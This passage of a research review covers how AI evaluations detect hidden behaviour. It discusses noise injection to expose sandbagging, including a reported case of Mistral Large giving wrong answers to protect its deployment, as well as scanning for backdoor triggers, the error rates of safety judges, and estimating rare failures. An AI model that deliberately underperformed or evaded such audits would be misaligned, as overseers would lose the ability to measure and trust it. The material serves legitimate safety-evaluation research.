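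That last result contradicts the assumption that noise only harms a model that isn't deliberately underperforming. A model can score below its ability for other reasons, such as misunderstanding the answer format or losing a useful habit in later training. Researchers call this under-elicitation, and noise can sometimes fix it. Taylor and colleagues compared each improvement ratio with how far the model had fallen below the original Llama-3.3-70B on the same task. The correlation was 0.74, and the trend was similar with and without the password. They conclude that noise reveals where a model underperforms but not why.

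The ratio probably exaggerates that correlation. A gain of 5 percentage points gives a ratio of 1.06 for a model that starts at 80% and 1.25 for one that starts at 20%, so low starting scores tend to produce high ratios. This effect would also cause false alarms. Tice and colleagues argue that the improvements are distinctive enough that testers don't need an honest model for comparison. The auditing game is good evidence against that, at least for models trained to imitate a weaker one.

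Training on a single correct example worked much better than noise. It raised Cedar's score from 75% to 92% on the reasoning test and Oak's from 28% to 64% on the hacking exercise. It also raised a harmless model's science score by 10 points, so it too could cause false alarms. Unlike training, noise doesn't require a correct example, which may not exist for an open-ended research task. But it needs many runs at different strengths and with different random numbers, which takes a lot of compute when each run is a long task.

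### Noise in the activations

A separate set of experiments in 2025 added noise to the activations of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, at the seventh of its 28 layers. The experimenter drew 64 answers at a temperature of 1 for each random noise pattern. The comparison without noise used the same temperature, so any difference came from the noise rather than from ordinary sampling.

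In the first experiment, the prompt contained example questions with a small square marking each correct answer, then a new question with a square beside a wrong answer. The model usually chose the marked answer but didn't mention the square when asked to explain its choice. Noise made the model mention the square more often. When the examples had no square, the model never mentioned one, so the noise was not producing the word at random.

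Noise also made the model more likely to tell a four-year-old that Santa is fictional, in a test that used pretending Santa is real as a harmless example of lying. In a third experiment, the model was prompted to answer arithmetic questions like a toddler who always makes mistakes. Noise clearly improved its accuracy when it had to answer immediately, but only moderately when it could reason first, because the reasoning already tended to override the instruction.

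The method did badly on a more realistic case, a password-locked model solving 32 difficult maths problems. Noise gave no improvement at temperature 0, and the best of 100 noise patterns gave a small one at temperature 1. The experimenter then tried to build on the occasional successes by collecting solutions from noisy copies and training the model on the best ones. This never really helped, even though the model would show its ability if given the password.

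This does not necessarily contradict the ratio of 5.00 that Tice and colleagues found on a password-locked maths model, because they added noise throughout the model's weights, used easier problems and reported the best result from each sweep. A ratio of 5 can also describe a small recovery, since a rise from 2% to 10% gives the same ratio as a rise from 15% to 75%.

Random noise may be an inefficient way to search for hidden behaviour, and may miss an ability that a better search would find. A model's internals can be changed in an enormous number of ways, and most of these changes do nothing useful. Another method trains the added pattern to have a large effect on later layers, without specifying what that effect should be. These patterns brought out the truthful answers more efficiently than random noise did. The method's developer later reported raising a password-locked model's score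 on hard maths problems from 3% to 23%.

None of this shows whether noise helps find unsafe answers to harmful requests. The one experiment in this set that tested this was inconclusive because the model often gave a helpful answer without any noise.

### When an occasional correct answer is useful

Noise usually produces many wrong answers for every hidden truth it brings out, so its value depends on whether the tester can tell them apart. Suppose a model that is hiding a password reveals it under noise in one reply out of 1,000 and gives some other string in the rest. A tester who can try every string on the lock will find the right one. Checking also works for a program that has to pass a set of tests or a maths problem with a known answer. Without a way to check, the tester has no reason to prefer the correct answer over the other candidates, and taking the most common one doesn't help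 when the truth is rare.

Questions about a model's intentions are much harder to check. If a noisy copy claims that it has been deceiving its developers, the claim might be true, or it might just be strange output caused by the noise. If noisy copies of a deceptive model and an honest model both make this confession 2% of the time, it is no evidence of deception. The tester would need to know how often noisy copies of honest models confess, and be sure that those models really were honest.

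Fuzzing gives stronger evidence of a model's ability than of its intent. Random numbers contain no knowledge of chemistry, so noise can't teach a model to pass a chemistry exam. If a noisy copy scores far above chance on questions the tester didn't use to choose the noise, the original model must have had most of the relevant knowledge. A harmful reply from a noisy copy is weaker evidence, because the noise may have prevented a refusal that the original would have given. It shows that the model can produce the reply, but not that any user would receive it.

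When noise raises a model's score on a hazardous-knowledge test, a developer can often use the higher score to choose safeguards without knowing whether the model was hiding something or just badly prompted. For training, Taylor and colleagues similarly suggest concentrating on bringing out a model's full ability, since this seems easier than proving that it was sandbagging. Proof of sandbagging would still matter to a developer deciding whether to trust the model in other situations.

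### Searching for planted triggers

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. An attacker can plant one by adding poisoned examples to a model's training data. Repeating ordinary prompts won't reveal the behaviour unless one of them happens to contain the trigger. Guessing an obscure trigger is impractical, because a three-word trigger drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 words could be any of 125 trillion sequences.

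Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced research towards a practical scanner for open-weight models. The scanner relies on backdoored models' tendency to memorise poisoned training examples. TechRadar's *As adoption grows confidence in safeguards must rise with it* explains that such a model can leak parts of these examples, including the trigger. The leak requires no added noise, because the unmodified model can already produce the text.

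The research also found that a trigger receives an unusually large share of the model's attention and makes its output less random. Phrases that resemble the trigger can often activate the backdoor, so a partial leak of the trigger may be enough to activate it.

The scanner depends on the model having memorised the poisoned data. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried it on a backdoor they had trained themselves and found only weak evidence of memorisation. A clean result is therefore not good evidence that a model has no backdoor.

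Haselhorst and colleagues propose comparing the suspect model with a trusted model. The tester trains the trusted model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the trusted model learns to copy the suspect model's ordinary behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The tester then runs both models on a wider range of prompts and looks for the prompts on which their activations differ most.

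One of the test backdoors made a model quote Voldemort when the user expressed an obsessive love of Harry Potter. On one measure, the difference between the two models was 204 standard deviations above normal for prompts with the trigger, compared with 3.7 for similar prompts without it. The method also ranked 518 groups of test prompts by how suspicious they looked. Its ranking scored 0.78 for this backdoor, where a perfect ranking would score 1 and a random one about 0.18.

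The test was somewhat easier than a real investigation. A model that knew nothing about the backdoors wrote the test prompts, but the researchers asked it to include a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, arguing that any large collection would contain them. This argument is plausible for a trigger like Harry Potter, but much less so for a meaningless string of characters.

### Planted concealment and the real thing

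Researchers planted most of the hidden behaviour in these experiments. They did so for a good reason, since they can measure whether a method works only if they know what the model is hiding. But a method that finds planted behaviour may not find concealment that develops by itself. The evidence differs by type:

| Origin of the hidden behaviour | What researchers have tested | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
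| An instruction in the prompt | Weight and activation noise | Often large improvements |
| Training by researchers | Weight and activation noise | From large improvements to none |
| An incentive in the prompt, without an instruction to underperform | Weight noise on Mistral Large | Full recovery in one small experiment |
| Training by the model's developer | Activation comparison for political censorship in Qwen2.5 | Better than random, by an amount that depended on the measure |
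| A model's own goals, developed during training | None of these experiments | Unknown |

The Mistral Large experiment comes closest to spontaneous sandbagging, but the researchers still wrote the note that gave the model its incentive. Tice and colleagues say they don't know whether noise would work on sandbagging that emerges during a model's original training. The censorship result is also only partly relevant, because a developer may have trained the behaviour deliberately. It came from the comparison method used by Haselhorst and colleagues, so it provides no evidence about noise.

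Spontaneous concealment could be easier or harder to disrupt than the planted kind. Cedar and Oak learned a fixed habit of imitating a weaker model, and probably had no developed understanding of themselves as deceptive. A model that has to work out when and how to sandbag would rely on a longer chain of reasoning, which noise might disrupt more easily. But its concealment might be closely linked to the abilities that the test measures, so noise strong enough to disrupt the concealment would also disrupt those abilities. Taylor and colleagues add that a real sandbagger might adapt to attempts to bring out its abilities, which a password-locked model doesn't do.

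If a model writes down its reasoning, fuzzing may not be the best way to uncover hidden behaviour. Mistral Large wrote that it was giving a wrong answer to protect its deployment, so anyone who read the transcript would have caught it without fuzzing.

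## How many of the failures found are real?

Some of the failures a sweep finds are mistakes by the judge, and the share can be large. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of safety judges, people agreed with a judge on only about a fifth of the responses it had flagged as harmful. Such mistakes affect sweeps more than ordinary benchmarks, because a tester who draws 100 responses to a prompt gives the judge 100 chances to flag one wrongly.

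### How small error rates add up

A false positive is a safe response that the judge labels unsafe, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe responses that the judge gets wrong in this way. Suppose a model only ever gives safe responses to some prompt. If the judge's mistakes are independent, the chance that it flags the prompt at least once in $K$ samples is

$$1 - (1-\text{FPR})^K$$

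This is the formula for real failures, with the judge's error rate in place of the model's. It gives these results for a perfectly safe prompt:

| FPR | 1 sample | 10 samples | 50 samples | 100 samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 92% | 99% |

With a false positive rate of 1%, a model that never produces anything unsafe would appear to fail on 63% of prompts after 100 samples per prompt. Keeping that figure to 5% would require a false positive rate of about 0.05%, or one mistake in 2,000 safe responses.

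Judge errors usually push the at-least-once rate up, because missed failures don't balance out the false positives. If a judge catches 80% of unsafe responses and a model gives five of them to a prompt, the judge will almost certainly catch at least one. Misses matter mainly for prompts that fail only once or twice in the whole sample.

### Why mistakes cluster

The 63% is only an illustration because it assumes that a judge's mistakes are independent, and real mistakes aren't. A judge tends to repeat a mistake on similar text, and responses to the same prompt are often similar. In the extreme case, a judge wrongly flags every response to 1% of the safe prompts and makes no other mistakes. Its FPR is still 1%, but after 100 samples per prompt it has flagged only 1% of the safe prompts. For an average FPR of 1%, the share of safe prompts flagged can therefore be anywhere between 1% and 63%.

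The audit shows how uneven the mistakes can be. The researchers sent 100 requests from HarmBench to four open-weight models, both in their original form and with four kinds of jailbreak. They kept the responses that one judge had flagged, and people labelled 6,642 of them on a five-point scale, where 3 or more meant harmful. Only 1,437, or 22%, were harmful. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless the wrong way round. It also reports that the number of responses falls with each step up the scale, which rules out 78% being in the top three steps.)

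Four other judges then labelled a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, where random guessing would be right half the time. Their accuracy varied with the request, the topic, the jailbreak and the model. For example, HarmBench's judge correctly labelled 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses to unaltered requests and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

These figures probably make judges look worse than they would in a typical sweep. The audit left out every response that the first judge had called safe, which must have removed many obvious refusals. One of the jailbreaks also made up to 10,000 attempts per request, which gives a judge many chances to make a mistake. The audit can't show how many real failures the first judge missed, because nobody labelled the responses it had called safe.

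Judges' mistakes can also cluster around a particular model's style. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study in which two different judges often misread one of Claude 2.1's ways of responding safely as harmful, but rarely made this mistake on other models. False positives then affect fewer prompts than the independent formula predicts, but they are harder to remove because another sample or another judge may repeat the mistake.

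### What judge errors do to the average

With one sample per prompt, there is a simple formula for the effect of judge errors. Let $\alpha$ be the true failure rate, and let the true-positive rate (TPR) be the share of unsafe responses that the judge catches. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected measured rate as

$$\text{TPR}\times\alpha + \text{FPR}\times(1-\alpha)$$

The first term counts the real failures that the judge catches, and the second counts its false alarms.

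They use it to show that a judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still make one look safer. In their example, both systems truly fail half the time, and the judge labels 80% of each system's responses correctly. The measured rates are nevertheless 0.46 and 0.60. Those numbers imply the following error rates:

| | True rate | TPR | FPR | Accuracy | Measured rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
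| System A | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| System B | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

For system B, the calculation is 0.90 × 0.50 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.60. The judge misses fewer real failures in B but raises more false alarms, and overall accuracy doesn't show the difference. The same can happen between two temperatures of a single model if one kind of text is harder for the judge to classify.

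A raw rate overstates a low true rate and understates a high one, as Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) explain in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. The two rates are equal at FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR), which is 0.40 for system A and 0.75 for system B. Most safety-trained models fail rarely, so their raw rates will usually be too high. If a model fails 1% of the time and the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 2%, the measured rate is 2.9%, and about two-thirds of the flagged responses are safe.

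### One experiment, four failure rates

The repeated-request experiment by Nguyen and colleagues shows how much the choice of judge can matter. With 100 responses to each of 50 harmful requests, the at-least-once rate depended heavily on who or what judged them:

| Judge | What counts as a failure | Requests with at least one failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keyword matching | The response contains no phrase from a list of refusals | 50 of 50 (100%) |
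| Fine-tuned classifier | The response gets a risk score above 0.5 | 40 of 50 (80%) |
| Qwen3-30B with a scoring guide | The response isn't a refusal and is specific and convincing enough | 25 of 50 (50%) |
| Informal reading by an author | The author considers the response a success | About 21 of 50 (42%) |

Some of the responses that keyword matching counted as failures were incoherent text with a few words from the request in it.

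The classifier was trained on pairs of responses in which people had preferred one for its helpfulness and harmlessness. When a request has several responses, a separate scoring model selects one for the classifier to assess.

Qwen3-30B, a language model from Alibaba, used StrongREJECT, a published scoring guide, to rate how specific and how convincing each response was from 1 to 5. The two ratings were combined into a score from 0 to 1. Ratings of 4 and 3 are enough to pass the 0.5 threshold, but two 3s are not. Refusals and responses with nothing relevant in them score zero.

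The judges in the table don't always rank in the same order from lenient to strict. In the same paper's tests of jailbreaks, the classifier found no successes among 150 attempts that used a fictional scenario, while Qwen3-30B found 56. When requests were translated into languages that are rare in training data, keyword matching counted 96% as successes and Qwen3-30B counted 2.7%. In many of those cases, the model had only translated the request back into English.

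Even the 50% could in principle consist entirely of false positives. If errors were independent, a false positive rate of 0.7% would be enough to flag half of the requests within 100 samples. The best evidence against this is that the author, on reading the results, largely agreed with Qwen3-30B about the requests it had flagged. That check is encouraging about false positives but provides little information about missed failures.

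Apart from the small test set and the unvalidated judge, the main limits are that the author read the responses without written criteria and that the experiment ran only once. Nguyen and colleagues also don't make clear which of the 100 responses each judge saw. If Qwen3-30B assessed only the response that the classifier's scoring model picked, it could have missed failures among the other 99. The safest reading is that the model gave real help at least once for a substantial minority of the requests, perhaps half.

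### How incoherent text bends the temperature curve

Models produce more incoherent text at high temperatures, and many judges handle it badly. Keyword matching counts it as compliance because it contains no refusal phrase, so the model looks more dangerous as the temperature rises. A judge that follows the StrongREJECT guide should count it as a refusal because it gives no useful information, which can make the model look safer as the temperature rises.

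In this made-up example, 40% of the responses turn into nonsense between temperatures 1 and 2, but the balance between refusals and harmful answers among the coherent ones stays the same:

| | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coherent refusals | 90% | 54% |
| Coherent harmful answers | 10% | 6% |
| Incoherent text | 0% | 40% |
| Failure rate by keyword matching | 10% | 46% |
| Failure rate by scoring guide | 10% | 6% |
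| Failure rate among coherent responses | 10% | 10% |

A tester using the first judge would report that failures more than quadrupled, while a tester using the second would report that they fell by 40%. Neither change comes from the model refusing more or less readily.

A tester can remove both distortions by labeling incoherent text separately and reporting all three shares at every temperature. The 6% is the right figure for how often a user would get harmful help at temperature 2. The 10% is a better guide to whether temperature weakens refusals, although in practice it will tend to be too low because long harmful answers break down more easily than short refusals.

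Classifiers can also misjudge nonsense. Chouldechova and colleagues note that the classifier from the 2023 study of 49 sampling settings flagged responses consisting only of placeholder tokens, such as the one that marks the end of a text. That study filtered out such responses. But Chouldechova and colleagues used the same classifier for their own runs, including those at temperatures of 1.5 and 2.0, and Nguyen and colleagues used it for the 80% figure above. Garbled text could therefore account for some of the rise that Chouldechova and colleagues saw at the highest temperatures, and for part of the at-least-once rate of 0.83 that they got by repeating 160 unmodified prompts at temperature 2.0.

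Response length may cause a similar distortion. HarmBench's developers found that measured attack success fell as they let models write longer responses. Extra text at the end rarely makes a harmful answer harmless, so Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that the judge's error rate changes with length. High temperatures make some models ramble until they reach the length limit, so a temperature sweep can change both the length and the coherence of responses.

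### When a judge disagrees with itself

Claude 3.5 Haiku, the judge in Larsen's sweep, sometimes gave identical responses different labels, both at temperature zero and at higher temperatures. Across all four temperatures, it did so for 0.44% of pairs of identical responses from Llama 3.1 8B and 3.61% of those from Qwen 2.5 7B.

These rates may be too low for responses in general, because identical responses are likely to be short stock refusals, which are easy to label. The eightfold gap between the two models means that a tester can't assume that a judge's consistency on one model holds for another.

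Running the judge with greedy decoding instead of at its default temperature should remove most of this noise, and it takes no extra compute. The labels can still be wrong, because a judge can make the same mistake every time.

Comparing two judges shows more. Larsen had Llama 3.1 70B label the same two models' responses, and it agreed with Claude 3.5 Haiku on 89.1% of about 35,000. Most of that agreement comes from refusals, which made up the bulk of the responses. On the responses that matter most, the two judges often differed:

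| Claude 3.5 Haiku's label | Responses | Llama 3.1 70B: refuse | Llama 3.1 70B: partial | Llama 3.1 70B: comply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refuse | 28,136 | 99% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| Partial | 3,954 | 40% | 47% | 13% |
| Comply | 2,915 | 32% | 19% | 49% |

Llama 3.1 70B agreed with fewer than half of Claude 3.5 Haiku's full-compliance labels and classified almost a third of those responses as refusals. Without human labels, nobody can tell which judge was right. But a tester who reported only the 89.1% would greatly overstate how reliable the hits are.

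### Checking hits and non-hits

The easiest check is to send every flagged response to a second judge. If each judge has a false positive rate of 1% and their mistakes are independent, both will flag only 0.01% of safe responses, and the chance of at least one false hit in 100 samples on a safe prompt falls from 63% to 1%. If the second judge repeats half of the first one's mistakes, the chance falls only to 39%.

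Judges share some mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges were nearly unanimous on some requests and still disagreed with the human labels. Three of the four judges were 51% to 59% accurate overall, but only 17% to 30% accurate on responses that all the other judges got wrong. A second judge is therefore a useful filter, especially if it works differently from the first, but it can't replace human review. Requiring both judges to agree also discards some real failures. If each independently catches 90% of them, the two together will confirm only 81%.

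People should then read some or all of the remaining hits. For an at-least-once rate, they can stop at the first real failure for each prompt, because one is enough to count that prompt.

The audit recommends collecting more than one hit per prompt, because several hits are better evidence than one. If 22% of hits are real and mistakes are independent, the chance that a prompt has at least one real failure is 22% after one hit, 71% after five and 92% after ten. Mistakes cluster, however, so the figures for five and ten hits are too high, since all the hits may come from the same misunderstanding.

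The audit also corrects success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision, the share of hits that are real. On one small Gemma model, this moved the jailbreak with the highest measured success rate to the bottom of the ranking. The correction is useful as a warning but gives only a rough estimate, because it applies the same discount to a prompt with one hit as to a prompt with ten and doesn't account for failures the judge missed.

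To find missed failures, people have to read responses that the judge called safe. Suppose a sweep produces 10,000 responses and the judge flags 200, of which people confirm 80. They also read 300 of the 9,800 unflagged responses, picked at random, and find nothing unsafe. That result is still consistent with a miss rate of up to 1%, or 98 missed failures, which is more than the 80 confirmed. It helps to read extra responses where a miss is more likely, such as those on which two judges disagree, as long as the tester gives them less weight when estimating the overall rate.

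Human labels contain errors too. A recheck of 90 of the labels bought for the audit agreed with 95% of them on whether the response was harmful. That is enough to show that most hits were false, but a 5% error rate is too high for measuring an FPR of 1%. For that, two people who don't know the temperature or the judge's verdict should label each response and settle their disagreements.

### Correcting the rates

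Once the tester knows the judge's error rates, the formula for the measured rate can be turned round:

$$\text{corrected rate} = \frac{\text{measured rate} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

Epidemiologists have used this correction for imperfect medical tests since 1978. If a judge with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 2% flags 5% of responses, the corrected rate is (5 − 2) / (90 − 2), or 3.4%. A measured rate below the false positive rate gives a negative result, which Lee and colleagues set to zero.

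Testers have to measure the judge's error rates on the same kind of responses they use to measure the failure rate. Suppose the true failure rate stays at 3.4% at a high temperature, but garbled text raises the judge's false positive rate (FPR) from 2% to 6%. The measured failure rate becomes 8.9%. A tester who corrects it with the old FPR gets 7.8% and wrongly concludes that failures have more than doubled.

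Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the mix of good and bad responses changes, provided the judge's error rates stay the same. A change of temperature can easily break that condition because it also changes the style of the text. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compares two models on exam questions and shows how misleading it can be to use the same error rates for both. A judge's TPR minus its FPR is 1 if the judge is perfect and 0 if it is useless. On biology questions, this difference was 0.09 for one judge on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. A biology comparison that used the same error rates for both models ranked the worse one first with high confidence.

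Fiedler compared models rather than temperatures, but the same arithmetic applies, so testers should estimate the judge's error rates separately at each temperature. They should also be wary of correcting results from a weak judge, because the correction then divides by a small number, which magnifies errors in the estimates.

Most of the effort goes into human labelling. When failures are rare, most of the uncertainty comes from the false positive rate, so most of the labels should go to safe responses. In the example with a corrected rate of 3.4%, about 500 labelled safe responses would give a margin of error of roughly ±1.4 percentage points, however many responses the sweep generated. At 500 per temperature, a sweep of four temperatures would need 2,000.

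The correction applies to the per-response rate. Putting a corrected average into the at-least-once formula would again ignore that prompts have different failure probabilities, and clustered mistakes would make the result even less reliable. For at-least-once rates, having people confirm a real failure for each flagged prompt is better. In an experiment the size of the one by Nguyen and colleagues, that means checking 25 requests.

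## Can a sweep predict how often a model will fail in use?

A sweep can predict how often a model will fail in use if its prompts and sampling settings match the real ones. Even then, an ordinary test reveals little about very rare failures, because popular services handle far more requests than anyone can test. Methods for forecasting large-scale failure rates from small tests work fairly well in the lab.

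### What a clean result rules out

Suppose a tester draws $n$ independent responses and none of them is unsafe. The true failure rate $p$ could still be above zero. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which the chance of $n$ safe responses in a row falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If none of n independent responses in a sweep is a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, where 3 approximates the natural logarithm of 20. After 1,000 clean responses the bound is 0.3%, which allows up to about 3,000 failures in a million similar queries. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about 3 million clean responses. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day. At that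 volume, even a failure rate of one in a million would mean about 2,500 failures a day.

The bound is the highest failure rate consistent with the result, and the true rate may be zero. It is valid only if the responses are drawn independently from the kind of traffic the tester cares about. A hundred clean responses to each of ten prompts give a bound of 0.3% for those ten prompts. These thousand responses may count as little more than ten observations about prompts in general, and the bound for ten observations is 26%.

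Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much a small test can miss. They sent 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreaks, to five open-weight models. For each request they compared one greedy response with 10,000 responses at a temperature of 1:

| Model | Requests that failed under greedy decoding | Requests that failed at least once in 10,000 samples |
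| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Judge errors probably inflate the last column, but the differences between models are informative. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look as safe as Phi-4 under greedy decoding, but they fail at least occasionally on more than twice as many requests.

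### Moving a rate to another temperature

A failure rate applies only to the temperature at which the tester measured it. Suppose a tester gets 1,000 clean responses at a temperature of 0.5, which is consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.3%. In a two-token model like the earlier example, raising the temperature to 1 would increase a 0.3% failure rate to 5.2%. Real models don't follow such a simple rule, and in some of them the average failure rate falls as temperature rises.

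In principle, a tester can convert the results by reweighting them, a method that statisticians call importance sampling. The estimated failure rate at the target temperature is

$$\hat{p}_{\text{target}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P_{\text{target}}(x_i)}{P_{\text{test}}(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

where $x_i$ is the $i$-th response and $h(x_i)$ is 1 if it is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. The fraction is the response's weight, its probability at the target temperature divided by its probability at the test temperature.

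In the original two-token example, "comply" has a probability of 11.9% at a temperature of 2 and 1.8% at a temperature of 1, so its weight is 1.8 divided by 11.9, or about 0.15. A tester who draws 1,000 samples at a temperature of 2 will get "comply" about 119 times. Multiplying 119 by 0.15 and dividing by 1,000 gives 1.8%, which is the rate at a temperature of 1.

The method becomes unreliable for long texts. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so small differences multiply. If each token is 1.05 times as likely at the target temperature, a 200-token response has a weight of $1.05^{200}$, or about 17,000. With a ratio of 0.95 per token, the weight is about 0.00004.

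Weights this uneven make the estimate too unreliable to use. The weights average at most 1 over all possible responses, so a weight of 17,000 can occur at most once in 17,000 responses on average. A tester who samples 1,000 responses will probably see no such weight, and will underestimate the failure rate if the responses that carry it are unsafe. If one does appear and is unsafe, it adds 17 (17,000 divided by 1,000) to the estimate, although the true rate can't exceed 1.

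Reweighting also requires that the test setting can produce every unsafe response that the target setting can, because reweighting cannot account for responses the test could never produce. Greedy decoding fails this condition, and top-p and top-k sampling can fail it too.

Angell and colleagues limit the problem by sampling only the first few tokens from a different distribution and the rest from the target. The probabilities of the later tokens are then the same in the numerator and denominator, so they cancel. The researchers used two versions of a model, but the algebra is the same for two temperatures. A tester could draw the first ten tokens at a high temperature and the rest at the target temperature, and a ratio of 1.05 per token would then give a weight of only 1.6. This should keep much of the benefit, because the opening words strongly affect whether a model refuses.

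### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Reweighting can also reduce the number of samples needed to measure rare failures. Angell and colleagues altered each model's activations so that it failed more often, sampled from the altered version, and weighted the responses to estimate the original model's failure rate. With 1,000 samples per request, the estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. The comparison excluded requests that never failed in the 10,000 samples, so it didn't test the smallest estimates, some of which are below one in a billion.

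The altered model also has to fail in the same ways as the original. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which makes a model less safe by changing its weights, warns that an altered model can fail often and still rarely produce some of the original's failures. The few examples of those failures that appear then get enormous weights in the estimate, and if none appear, the estimate is far too low.

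This line of research began with *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), which studied the narrower problem of how often a random input would make a small model output one particular token. The models always chose the highest-scoring token, so the randomness came from the input. Wu and Hilton ran about 4.3 billion random inputs for each type of text to get reference probabilities, which let them check estimates as low as one in a billion.

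Some of their methods searched for inputs that triggered the token and then reweighted them. Another split the model's activations into two parts and recombined them, turning $n$ real examples into $n^2$ artificial ones. The search methods had the lower average error. However, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) points out that the scoring included a correction based on the known answers, which a tester wouldn't have. Without that correction, the search methods often gave estimates of exactly zero for the rarest tokens, while the recombination method tended to overestimate.

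Parulekar and Liu propose splitting a rare event into more common steps, such as treating a one-in-a-million event as six steps that each have a one-in-ten chance. Their estimates were less biased than those from recombination, but the errors varied more from token to token. A developer who cares most about not missing a danger might still prefer the method that overestimates the probability.

Liu and colleagues apply a similar idea to whole responses. They start many responses to one prompt, pause at intervals, and copy those that seem to be heading towards a failure. Suppose 2 of 100 partial responses seem to be heading that way. Each of the 100 represents 1% of the probability. The software replaces those two with 50 copies, each representing 0.04%, and reduces the other 98 to 50. If five of the copies end in a failure and no other response does, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.04%,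 or 0.2%.

Liu and colleagues prove that this estimate is right on average no matter how the software groups the partial responses, although poor grouping makes it noisier. Every token comes from the original model, so the method doesn't need an altered version of it. A tester can also change the definition of a failure later and reuse the same responses.

### Forecasting the worst prompts

Estimating the failure rate for one prompt doesn't tell a developer what will happen across a million different prompts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tackle this by forecasting how bad the worst prompts will be. Their method has five steps:

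1. Measure the failure probability $p$ of each query in a test set. They call it the elicitation probability.
2. Convert each probability to a score, $-\log(-\log p)$. A higher probability gives a higher score.
3. Keep the ten highest scores. In a set of 1,000 queries, the highest marks roughly the top 0.1% and the tenth the top 1%.
4. Fit a straight line between these scores and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
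5. To forecast a deployment of $n$ queries, extend the line to a share of $1/n$ and convert the score back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate floods worse than any on record. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, which makes the relationship in step 4 a straight line.

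On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies $-\log p$ by the same factor. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a failure probability of 1 in 100,000 and the worst in 1,000 has 1 in 10,000. In base 10, $-\log p$ has fallen from 5 to 4, a factor of 0.8. The forecast continues the pattern:

| Number of queries | $-\log_{10} p$ for the worst query | Failure probability of the worst query |
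| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 5 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 3.2 | 1 in 1,600 |
| 100,000 | 2.56 | 1 in 360 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.05 | 1 in 110 |

Jones and colleagues tested the method with questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each, and they made forecasts for versions of Claude from 2024 using 100 to 1,000 of the queries. In most tests they calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, which is much cheaper than sampling full responses. They compared the method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores, and forecast three quantities:

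| Forecast | Typical error, ten highest scores | Typical error, bell curve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failure probability of the worst query | 50-fold | 250-fold |
| Share of queries whose failure probability exceeds a threshold | 6- to 7-fold | 2,000- to 11,000-fold |
| Chance of at least one failure, with one response per query | 20-fold | 300-fold |

(These factors are conversions of average errors on a logarithmic scale, and the last row uses 1,000 test queries.)

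The forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of 10 of the truth 72% of the time. If that figure and the 50-fold average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Forecasts are usually decent but sometimes far off, probably because ten scores from one small test set can be unrepresentative. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve, so it is less likely to give a developer false reassurance.

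Results were better in a smaller test that sampled full responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. The predicted probability for the worst query was typically off by a factor of about 1.5, but the true probabilities were higher in this test, which leaves less room for large errors. In only 75% of cases did the method correctly predict whether the worst query would fail more than half the time.

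The key assumption is that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. The experiments guaranteed this, because the "deployment" queries came from the same pool as the test queries. Jones and colleagues didn't study what happens when the two distributions differ.

### How failures grow with the sample budget

Jones and colleagues forecast failure rates for the prompts most likely to fail, but a tester predicting the at-least-once rate over many more samples has to forecast them for the most resistant prompts, since the others will have failed already. Putting each prompt's observed failure rate into the accumulation formula doesn't work, because the formula then treats a prompt with no failures in 100 samples as one that never fails.

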